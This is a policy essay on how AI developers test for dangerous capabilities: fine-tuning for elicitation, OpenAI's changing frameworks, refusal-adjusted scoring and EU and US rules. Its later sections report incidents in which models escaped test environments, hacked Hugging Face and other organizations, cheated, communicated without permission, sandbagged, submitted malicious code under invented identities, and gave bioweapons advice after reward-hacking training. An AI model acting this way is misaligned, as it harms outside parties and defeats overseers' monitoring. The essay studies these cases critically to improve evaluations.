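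This makes the release of gpt-oss easier to defend in hindsight, at least for hacking, because stronger models have since overtaken whatever risk it added at the time. But the existence of those models isn't evidence of whether gpt-oss itself was below the High threshold.

Moonshot's test of a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking material is partly comparable to OpenAI's study. But it covers only hacking, and training a model without those cuts is different from training the finished model further for attacks.

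A developer repeating OpenAI's study today could not rely on the same comparisons. If its fine-tuned model beat o3, the developer could no longer argue that the model must be below the High threshold because o3 was below it, and would need direct evidence of whether the model reached it. Comparisons with other open models would also be less reassuring, because those models now score so much higher that a new one could be dangerous while adding little to what they can already do. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this in 2025, writing that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

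## What have developers promised to test, and what do their reports show?

OpenAI's current rules call for fine-tuning tests before it publishes a model's weights, a requirement that applied to gpt-oss. Its earlier rules promised such tests regardless of how it would release the model. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of its leading models, so it may not have tested whether those that score low would still do so after being trained for misuse. Under the earlier rules, it should have.

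### The promise of December 2023

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labeled a beta, OpenAI (2023) promised to rate its models from low to critical in four categories: hacking, persuasion, acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would rate each category both before and after applying safeguards, which it called "mitigations".

The rating before safeguards was supposed to describe the worst case OpenAI knew of. To find it, the company would test base models with carefully tailored prompts, and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" (a way of using the model to cause harm).

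The text around this promise suggests that OpenAI had to train the model to be good at the harmful task, and not only to stop refusing questions about, say, biology. OpenAI wanted a model "specifically tailored" to each field, and one reason it gave for rating the fields separately was that fine-tuning might bring out more ability in a particular field. But it didn't say how much training it would do or with what data, so a short run on a few hundred examples could arguably have counted.

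OpenAI also promised to run these tests before, during and after training, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had more than doubled. A 16-fold increase is four doublings. Making one fine-tuned version for each of the four categories at every doubling would have required about 16 versions for a single new model.

OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower. The rating before safeguards determined how closely the company had to guard the weights against theft. Fine-tuning the model for that earlier rating made sense even if customers could not retrain it, because anyone who stole the weights could.

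### What changed in 2025

In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI replaced this with a test on a variant of the model with a negligible rate of refusals. The document mentions fine-tuning only in parentheses, as an example of how testers should adapt their methods to the access that outsiders will have ("doing finetuning if the weights will be released"). The company's later Frontier Governance Framework mentions neither kind of test.

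| OpenAI document | Safeguard-free variant promised? | Task-specific fine-tuning promised? | Under what condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Yes | Yes, for each kind of misuse | None tied to the form of release |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Yes, with negligible refusals on the tests | Sometimes | Depends on expected access, such as published weights |
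| Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None given |

A good argument for the narrower rule is that someone who can only type prompts can't retrain a model, so a fine-tuned score would overstate what that person could get out of it. Each release also adds more fine-tuning work. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, backed by occasional deeper studies. It didn't give this as its reason for dropping the fine-tuning promise, but making 16 special versions of each model would have been hard on that schedule.

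The narrower rule is circular, though. OpenAI tests the model on the assumption that the weights will stay inside the company, but the result helps decide how hard the company must work to keep them there. Suppose a closed model scores just below the High mark, and a week of biology training would take it well above. OpenAI would rate the model below High, so the rules wouldn't require the stronger security that goes with a High rating. Anyone who then stole the weights could do the training.

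How much this matters depends on how well OpenAI protects models that it rates below High. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person among its protections for unreleased weights, without tying them to a rating. If those protections can stop a capable thief, the circularity is mostly theoretical, but otherwise the 2023 rule was better.

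Version 2 has another gap for models that OpenAI retrains itself. If the company fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already rated below High, or distills it by training a smaller model on its outputs, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. That is sensible for a version trained to write shorter emails, but training a model on specialist biology is itself a reason to test it again.

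OpenAI has a stricter rule for when it starts offering customers fine-tuning of a model, which can require the model to be assessed again. Self-serve fine-tuning is now closing, so this rule will probably apply less often.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company's list of changes omitted the removal of its fine-tuning promise. OpenAI explained other revisions in version 2, such as dropping persuasion as a category and moving nuclear risks into a group for further research. Readers who relied only on those explanations could easily have kept believing that a low score took fine-tuning into account.

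Adler also said that dropping a commitment is better than keeping it and ignoring it. That seems right, because an ignored commitment misleads the people who rely on it. But dropping a commitment avoids this only if people know it was dropped, so the omission from the list is the more serious of the two complaints.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that would address this kind of omission, but it does not cover the Preparedness Framework, where Adler found the omission. The rule is part of the separate Frontier Governance Framework and requires OpenAI to record material changes to that framework, with its reasons, in a changelog and publish them within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore drop the remaining fine-tuning language from the Preparedness Framework, which is still in use, without triggering the rule.

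### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Even version 2 may not last much longer. In August 2026 OpenAI said its framework no longer fit the systems it was building, Constantin reported. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

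Better elicitation is meant to prevent that mistake, but the changes OpenAI announced at the time were mostly about containing a capable model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes stronger monitoring, alignment work and security for research environments. The new monitoring increases computing costs by roughly 20%, according to Constantin, and is mandatory for reinforcement learning on the company's more capable models.

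OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. In September, it still assessed Astra's hacking ability using version 2's definition of Critical, which concerns attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The 2023 definition required working attacks across all software projects. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI also rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for hacking in November, so it was still using the old scale then.

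OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework for this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It would be a natural place to explain how hard the developer tried to bring out a model's abilities. The framework may become a separate document, but for now OpenAI should be held to version 2.

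### A refusing model and two sets of scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) shows how the company applied version 2 to a leading closed model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology and chemistry, based partly on four tests of laboratory knowledge. It ran these tests on a model trained to refuse some of the questions.

OpenAI dealt with the refusals by scoring each test twice, first counting every refusal as wrong and then counting every refusal as right. It calls the second score "refusal-adjusted". Unlike a refusal-corrected score, it is calculated as if the model would have answered every refused question correctly, so it is an upper bound on the true score.

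OpenAI reported the raw scores, adjusted scores and danger marks shown in this table, and the other two columns follow from them. Subtracting the raw score from the adjusted score gives the share of questions on which the model lost a point by refusing. Dividing the raw score by the share of questions that remains gives the refusal-corrected score. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Raw score | Adjusted score | Implied refusals | Refusal-corrected score | Danger mark |
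|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 7.3 | 60.2 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4 | 45.4 | 4.0 | 43.1 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.4 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 63.5 | 15.0 | 57.0 | 36.4 |

The tacit knowledge test is an example of how much the scoring of refusals can matter. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and apparently refused 16. The 80% mark required 48 correct answers, so Astra needed to know at least 10 of the 16 it refused. If it did as well on those as on the questions it answered, it would have known about 14. Counting refusals as wrong would have put Astra below the mark, although its knowledge was probably above it.

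OpenAI cautiously treated the scores on three of the four tests as above their thresholds. The ProtocolQA score stayed below its threshold even with every refusal counted as correct. Refusals therefore can't explain the low score, though weak prompting or a lack of training still could.

The ProtocolQA result is also odd because it is only slightly better than an older model's. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's o3 scored 39.2% with its refusals removed and a browser available. GPT-6 Astra, released more than a year after o3, scored between 41.4% and 45.4%. On TroubleshootingBench, the score rose from 32.2% to at least 48.4% between the same two models. The two studies may have used different settings, so the comparison is rough. But the small gain on ProtocolQA may mean that something besides the models' knowledge limits scores, such as how strictly the grader compares answers with the official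 ones. OpenAI relied heavily on ProtocolQA when it rated gpt-oss below High.

Adjusted scores also rise as a model becomes more cautious, even if its knowledge is unchanged. A hypothetical model that would get 60% right on any set of questions has an adjusted score of 64% if it refuses 10% of them. If better safety training makes it refuse 40%, its adjusted score rises to 76%. OpenAI saw this with Astra and attributed large jumps on some tests mostly to safety training.

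The promise in version 2 was good because a model with negligible refusals would have given one score for each test, which OpenAI could have compared with earlier models' scores. For the High tests, OpenAI instead reported a range, which was 27 points wide on tacit knowledge. It could have run these tests on the helpful-only version of Astra that it used for other biology tests in the same report.

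OpenAI gave Astra the High rating and the safeguards, and a more exact score would have led to the same decision.

Anthropic ran several biology tests on an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.1, which may not match the finished model. OpenAI's method for the High tests avoids that uncertainty but gives a wide range of scores. If a report gave both kinds of score for each test, readers could check one against the other.

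### The tests for the Critical tier

The more consequential claim in Astra's report is that the model is below Critical in biology. A model reaches that tier if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Under Version 2, OpenAI should halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI needed to rule out both abilities to support this claim, so underestimating the model would have had serious consequences.

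OpenAI introduced three new tests for this tier and kept one. They all use harmless or contained stand-ins for dangerous work:

- For AAV, a virus used to carry genes in gene therapy, the model predicts how well variants of the virus's shell will package.
- For SHP2, a well-studied human protein, it predicts how single changes affect the protein's function.
- In the coronavirus test, it predicts how well spike proteins from bat coronaviruses get into cells with different mammals' receptors. The original experiments used test viruses that could not reproduce.
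- In the phage test, it predicts which mutations will appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolves.

OpenAI reported results for both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version on the three new tests. On the phage test, a lower score is better.

| Test | Critical mark | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
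| Coronavirus | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Phage | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third, and no result came close to the threshold. Refusals evidently did not lower scores much on these tasks. OpenAI kept its promise about variants more fully here than elsewhere in the report.

The AAV result is much closer to the threshold, at 0.072 below it. Maiwald and colleagues scored their protein models in a similar way, and fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements raised its average score on viral mutations by 0.073. That was a different kind of model on a different task, so the result doesn't show that training would take Astra over the threshold, only that a gain of the necessary size is plausible.

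However, the AAV test already provides part of what fine-tuning would. The model gets measured results for 5,000 variants before it predicts the results for 1,100 others, and it can write and run programs to look for patterns. An outsider fine-tuning the model would probably start with similar data. Any further gain would have to come from changing the model itself, or from more and better measurements.

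How reassuring the other gaps are depends on where OpenAI set the thresholds. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the phage test it also used a baseline from the data. OpenAI says that setting these thresholds is difficult and that it expects to revise both the methods and the thresholds. If the right threshold for SHP2 were 0.45 instead of 0.60, Astra would be 0.05 away from it, and a little task-specific training could determine whether it crossed the threshold.

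A test that OpenAI is retiring shows how a safeguard-free version of a model can help diagnose a suspicious result. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that exactly one always did. Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. If the score is the share of sets solved, choosing one candidate at random would have scored about 20%.

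Refusals probably don't explain Astra's score of 0.0%, because the helpful-only version scored the same. The more likely cause is the way both versions approached the task, or the scoring, so the result is poor evidence that Astra lacked the underlying knowledge. OpenAI also found that some earlier snapshots had worked out the number of correct answers from a label left in the test software, so the test could overstate a model's knowledge too.

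### Not done, or not reported?

OpenAI mentions no task-specific training in its account of these biology tests. It says it tried several elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It warns that the results are a lower bound, because "additional prompting or fine-tuning" and other methods might bring out more capability. This wording leaves it unclear whether OpenAI had already done some fine-tuning, since "additional" could apply to both "prompting" and "fine-tuning" or only to "prompting".

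OpenAI probably did no fine-tuning for biology. Version 2 makes fine-tuning depend on the expected access to a model, and OpenAI was not publishing Astra's weights. The company has also promised to disclose the scope of its testing for major releases, and it would be strange to list scaffolds and prompts but leave out a large training run. But OpenAI reserves the right to summarize or redact what it publishes, so the omission doesn't prove that it did no fine-tuning.

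OpenAI can evidently do such training on a closed model, since it did so with o4-mini while preparing the gpt-oss study. Leaving such a test out of a report is therefore a choice about effort, disclosure or both.

What a critic may fairly say depends on which of these is true:

- If OpenAI did no task-specific training on Astra, it was following its current rules and would have been breaking the 2023 ones. The objection is then to the rules.
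- If it did the training and left it out, it followed a stricter practice than its rules require but withheld evidence that readers need to judge the Critical result.

One sentence in the report would settle which objection applies.

OpenAI found in tests that Astra could underperform without being detected when told to do so. Version 2 covers this under sandbagging and lists as possible responses an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance, or a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. Fine-tuning on worked examples is the obvious candidate for the elicitation method, since it quickly restored performance in the models that Jang and colleagues had trained to hide their skills.

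OpenAI could reply that version 2 defines sandbagging as both an ability and a propensity. Astra showed the ability when instructed to, and in OpenAI's broader tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. That is a reasonable answer about whether the rule applies, but it is less reassuring about the Critical scores. Testing the helpful-only version can't rule out sandbagging, because a model may answer every question and still deliberately underperform.

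The missing training matters more for some risk categories than for others. In hacking, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest tier, so a better score would not have changed the rating. In AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, it rated the model below High. Two months later it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in that category, according to EconoTimes, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below High. So only the claims about self-improvement and about biology at the Critical tier still depend on thorough elicitation.

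### What outside reviewers asked for, and what has improved

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims. The companies often reported that their models did well on biology and hacking tests without explaining why these results meant that a model was safe. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were failing to bring out their models' full abilities, and sharing too little for outsiders to tell how badly.

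OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra addresses part of this criticism. It gives a danger threshold for every biology test discussed here and explains roughly where each one came from. For three of the High tests, the threshold is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, and for tacit knowledge it is the score of the experts' most common answers. Readers can dispute these choices, which they could not do for gpt-oss because OpenAI would not share its biology thresholds with METR.

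The report is less clear about how OpenAI turned the scores into a rating. Scores above the mark on three of four tests led OpenAI to rate Astra High, but it calls that rating precautionary and says laboratory studies could change it. OpenAI also thinks two of the four tests may be saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and is considering dropping both. If it had dropped them before testing Astra, the model would have scored above the mark on one of the remaining tests and below it on the other, ProtocolQA.

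OpenAI does well on scoring when measured against STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025. For the virology test, it explains that the model must select every true statement and no false one, and it gives results with refusals counted both ways. This improves on the vague "low-refusal" label that Bowen and colleagues criticized. OpenAI also says that its ordinary model has refusal training, and it states where it used the helpful-only version. But it doesn't explain how it made that version, so readers can't tell whether the process might have weakened the model.

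The description of the virology test also leaves out the number of runs. The score of 55.78% must be an average over several attempts, because no whole number of correct answers out of the test's 322 questions gives that percentage. Averaging is good practice, but the average alone doesn't show how often the model got each question right. That matters because a user who can try repeatedly needs only one good answer, and someone planning to train the model with reinforcement learning would want to know which questions it sometimes solves.

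The biggest practical improvement since 2025 is that some testers can now compare versions of the same model, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra and Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These comparisons measure how much refusals or filtered data lower a model's score.

OpenAI is also moving toward tests that are harder to pass by recalling published work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights three in the November report. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop new prediction methods for computational biology. The third test, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model can carry out on its own.

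Refusals should be less of a problem on such tasks, because the subject matter gives models little reason to refuse. Bio-Probe is small, however, and each of its 21 results makes up almost 5% of the test. OpenAI describes all three as exploratory. Such tasks also strengthen the case for task-specific training in one respect. Models have had less chance to practice predicting unpublished experiments than answering exam questions, and a modest amount of training might help most when a task is unfamiliar.

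## Must testing before release include the fine-tuning outsiders could do?

OpenAI's current rules allowed it to rate GPT-6 Astra without first training the model on dangerous biology. People who work on testing disagree about whether any rules should allow that. Some want developers to train and test the most capable version they can make, however they plan to release the model. Others want developers to try only what a likely attacker could do. A developer that already treats its model as dangerous may also have good reason to skip the training.

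### Test the most capable version

Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argues for always fine-tuning models for safety testing in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025). He argues that companies underestimate their models' risks because they don't test versions trained specifically to show how far a dangerous ability, such as designing new biological weapons, can go.

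This argument is strong because running an unnecessary test does much less harm than skipping a needed one. A developer that fine-tunes a model and finds nothing much has lost some staff time and computing power. If it skips the test and somebody later trains the published weights into something dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, commented under the essay that the problem was old. When Kokotajlo's team started work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, Kokotajlo thought the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. Everyone agreed that it would, and that weaker methods would do in the meantime. Almost three years later, fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

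A weak test can be "worse than useless" in the sense that a low score may lead a developer to conclude that its model is safe and give it lighter safeguards. A developer that has run no test at least knows that it doesn't know what its model can do.

Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the developer releases it, because people keep building better scaffolds for it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 rules, argues similarly that no small team, however skilled, can find every capability that people on the internet will find after release. By this reasoning, nobody can literally test the most capable version before release.

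Adler largely accepted this but made a narrower complaint, that companies sometimes already have versions specialized for one field and don't seem to test those either. That omission is much harder to excuse, since the company has already paid for the training.

### Match the attacker

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework ties testing to the access outsiders will have. The best argument for this is that a capability evaluation is meant to predict what particular people could do with a model. If the test assumes training those people can't do, a model may look dangerous when it isn't, and biology researchers may lose access to a useful tool without making anyone safer.

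Matching the attacker isn't always less work. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned that a determined attacker may put in far more effort than the developer's own staff. Once a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can do almost anything to the model. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI as saying that such a release should involve considering how "a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including by fine-tuning.

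People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. For this reason, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers need tests that involve such tampering to evaluate the real risks.

Both approaches require fine-tuning for open-weight models, so the disagreement is about closed models. The weakness of matching the attacker there is that the developer has to predict who will attack the model, and with what access, for as long as it exists.

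### Assume the threshold is crossed

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. It then applied its strictest security to all work involving the model, without waiting for the further evaluations that placed Astra at the Critical level in September.

Once a developer has decided to act as if a model is dangerous, training it to score higher adds little. The experts who would do that training could instead try to get past the safeguards, which now have to prevent the harm. Skipping this training also avoids creating a more dangerous version of the model that somebody could steal.

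Precaution slows development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of a security incident and partly because of the preliminary evidence about Astra. A developer facing such delays will be tempted to assume less and look for a reassuring test result instead.

This approach also needs safeguards that work. If a developer assumes that an open-weight model has crossed a threshold, it can't rely on a monitored service, because people can download the model and run it themselves. Acting on that assumption therefore usually means not publishing the weights.

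### Why rule-out claims are the hard case

Fine-tuning a model before release is worthwhile mainly if the result could change what the developer does. Suppose that a score of 60% on some test marks the High threshold and 85% the Critical one, and that fine-tuning could add up to 15 points. These numbers are invented, but they show when the training matters:

| Score before fine-tuning | Highest plausible score after it | Could fine-tuning change the rating? |
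|---|---|---|
| 35% | 50% | No, the model stays below High |
| 50% | 65% | Yes, it could reach High |
| 65% | 80% | No, it is already High and stays below Critical |
| 75% | 90% | Yes, it could reach Critical |

In the two rows where the answer is yes, the developer claims that the model is below a threshold, and the gap is small enough for fine-tuning to close. A model above a threshold stays there whatever fine-tuning adds.

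It is hard to know that fine-tuning could add at most 15 points and not 30. In the gpt-oss study, biology training never added more than five points to a score, but that model had already had a lot of reward training. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the assumptions behind this kind of testing, calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". The gain measured on one model is therefore a rough guide to the gain on the next, and a developer relying on it should leave a generous margin.

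### Stolen weights

Anyone who steals a closed model can retrain it as freely as an open one. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before release does little about this, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist. Withdrawing a model from sale doesn't end the risk of theft while the company keeps the weights. METR recommends testing before a company's staff start using the model widely, or earlier.

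The risk that someone will steal a closed model's weights is a good reason to include fine-tuning in its testing. But if testing ends a week before release, someone could have stolen the weights months earlier. To help developers decide how well to guard a model, the testing has to happen during development, perhaps on an unfinished version.

Some thieves could afford the training. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of rules for "general-purpose AI", describes a non-state attacker as a group with the skills of about ten experienced computer security professionals, several months and up to €1 million. That budget is smaller than the millions of dollars assumed in the gpt-oss study, but much of it would be left for training if the theft was cheap.

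A developer that leaves fine-tuning out of its tests because customers can't do it should therefore have to justify separately its claim that its security is good. In July 2026, AI agents under test gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company's summary mentions no theft of weights, but the intrusion makes it harder to assume that security is good.

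A developer might reply that a stolen model gives the thief only a temporary advantage. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models were six to 12 months behind closed ones. If that still holds, the thief would have the stolen model's abilities for some months before others could download a model with the same abilities. That head start would matter more for a weapon that somebody needs to build only once than for ordinary crime.

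### Fine-tuning services and sandbagging

A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data, but screening can fail, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have tampered with models through such services. The developer can closely match what an attacker could do by running its test through the same service that customers will use. The test then measures the effect of the screening as well as the training.

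Developers can also use such a service as a trial before an open release. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. The trial is informative only if some customers try hard to misuse the model, and a patient attacker may wait until the weights are released.

Sandbagging is a more serious problem for the idea of matching the attacker. If a model hides an ability during tests but shows it elsewhere, a user with no training budget could get more out of it than the developer's testers did. Fine-tuning then serves to check whether the original score was accurate, not to imitate an attacker. Jang and colleagues found that training on worked examples exposed hidden abilities in models they had taught to underperform. A developer that sees signs of sandbagging therefore has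 a reason to fine-tune even a model offered only through a chat window.

### Cost and pace

Every field needs its own training material, a reliable way to grade answers and a separate set of questions for the final test. The commentary on OpenAI's 2023 framework said that bringing out a model's full potential at every doubling of computing power would not be "a fast or cheap thing to do".

Developers now have little time to test fine-tuned versions of a model before release. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks later. SecureBio had 18 days from getting access to the newer model to submitting its final report. A careful fine-tuning study in each field would be hard to fit into that schedule if the team had to start from scratch.

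Testing before release usually wouldn't have to include the fine-tuning outsiders could do. A team can reuse most of the questions and grading software from one model to the next, so the first study should be the most expensive. The team can also focus on claims that fine-tuning might overturn. For GPT-6 Astra, that would have meant two projects, one testing the claim that the model was below High in self-improvement and the other the claim that it was below Critical in biology. OpenAI's 2023 promise would have required far more projects.

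Cost is therefore a good reason not to fine-tune every model in every field, but a weak reason to skip fine-tuning when a developer claims that a model is below a risk threshold and the result is close. A developer that can't fine-tune the model in time shouldn't use a weaker test to justify the lower rating, but it can still act as if the model has crossed the threshold.

### What the law and official codes demand

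The European Union comes closest to requiring fine-tuning. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can meet them by following the Code of Practice or in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026.

An appendix to the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods must minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match "the capabilities of potential misuse actors" as well as the expected use. The examples listed include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools, prompts and more computing time.

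So the Code mentions fine-tuning but doesn't require it in every case. A developer of a closed model could argue that its likely attackers can't retrain the model. A regulator could answer that the methods must also minimize deception, which the Code defines to include a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and that prompts alone may not achieve that.

The preamble helps the regulator somewhat. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it says developers will often need state-of-the-art measures "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. A developer whose model scores far below a threshold could probably rely on that exception. One whose model scores just below it, without any fine-tuning, would have a much weaker case. But the preamble also says effort should be proportionate to the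 risk.

The Code is clearer about versions without safeguards. In assessing risk, it generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". It also says that a model may have versions "fine-tuned for different purposes". If a company already has an unusually capable biology version, it would be hard to argue that the assessment excludes it. Including such a version is close to what Adler wanted. It is less certain whether the definition covers a version that only an outsider might create.

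The timing of the required testing is less suited to the danger of theft. Developers must carry out a full assessment at least before putting a model on the European market. They must also run lighter tests during development, but these don't have to meet the appendix's standards for elicitation.

The Code usually requires independent outside evaluators too. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a developer can avoid this if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

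The Future of Life Institute compared this standard with what eight developers had reported by November 2025. It found that Anthropic used helpful-only versions in its biology and other weapons-related tests. OpenAI mentioned custom training, such as helpful-only versions, but didn't specify which tests used it. Google DeepMind reported scaffolds, tools, prompts and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and its comparison lists no task-specific fine-tuning for any of the eight developers. Those models are now about a year old or more, so the comparison shows how far practice was from the Code's examples then but doesn't show who complies today.

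American state laws leave more to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how they go about "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. The law mentions fine-tuning only as part of the computing power that determines whether a model is covered.

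A developer in California therefore has to follow its own published methods, whatever they are. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not commit the company to fine-tuning tests, so the state has no such commitment to enforce under it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither account lists a requirement to fine-tune models as part of testing. The Illinois audits could still matter if auditors ask how a developer knows that a model is below a threshold.

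### When the tests cause harm

More thorough testing can be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a difficult hacking test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it never meant to release. It had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the filters it uses in its products to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test, and they obtained some private data there.

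The "primary lesson" in OpenAI's first account, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), is that security and safety must keep pace with models' abilities. In its fuller report in August, OpenAI said that the models had cheated, kept trying when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and taken on one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the models discussed among themselves were among those 198.

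The company also found that it could have reduced the danger considerably. If its August monitoring had been running on this test, staff would have been alerted more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed some of the warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were.

OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to break into the surrounding infrastructure. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This setup is harder to apply to capability evaluations than monitoring, because the instructions might also lower the model's score. A monitor that stops a run only when the model leaves the permitted area shouldn't affect its performance on the task.

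Outside testers had problems too. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes an incident at Irregular, a security company that tests models. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but it had set up the environment incorrectly. One model broke into a real website because the site shared its name with the fictional target.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations in six of those runs, all involving Irregular's environment. The review had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth incident, from January.

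The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, to match what a human attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that models took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

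The difference between six runs in 141,006 and 10 in 122 shows how much the set-up can matter, not that AISI was more careless. AISI had opened the internet to every run and set a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

None of these reports describes a model that testers had fine-tuned for attacks. The Claude models in Anthropic's three original incidents had their usual safety training and lacked only the external safeguards. A developer that applied Adler's advice to hacking would be running a more capable and probably less restrained model.

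The training could also introduce new problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to that degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

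Training a model by rewarding it for solving hacking puzzles is an obvious way to measure what fine-tuning can add, but the model will be able to cheat on some of the puzzles. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. A team assembling puzzles quickly before a release might well end up with a larger share of flawed ones.

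The danger varies a lot between fields, however. A model that predicts how mutations affect a protein needs no internet access, and the main risk is that someone steals the fine-tuned version. Hacking tests are far more hazardous, but for models that OpenAI already rates Critical for hacking, fine-tuning for hacking is the least necessary kind as well as the most dangerous. Fine-tuning is more necessary for testing AI self-improvement, where GPT-6.2 Sol is still rated below High, and those tests are likely to need a model that can write and run code.

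### Who should run the tests, and where

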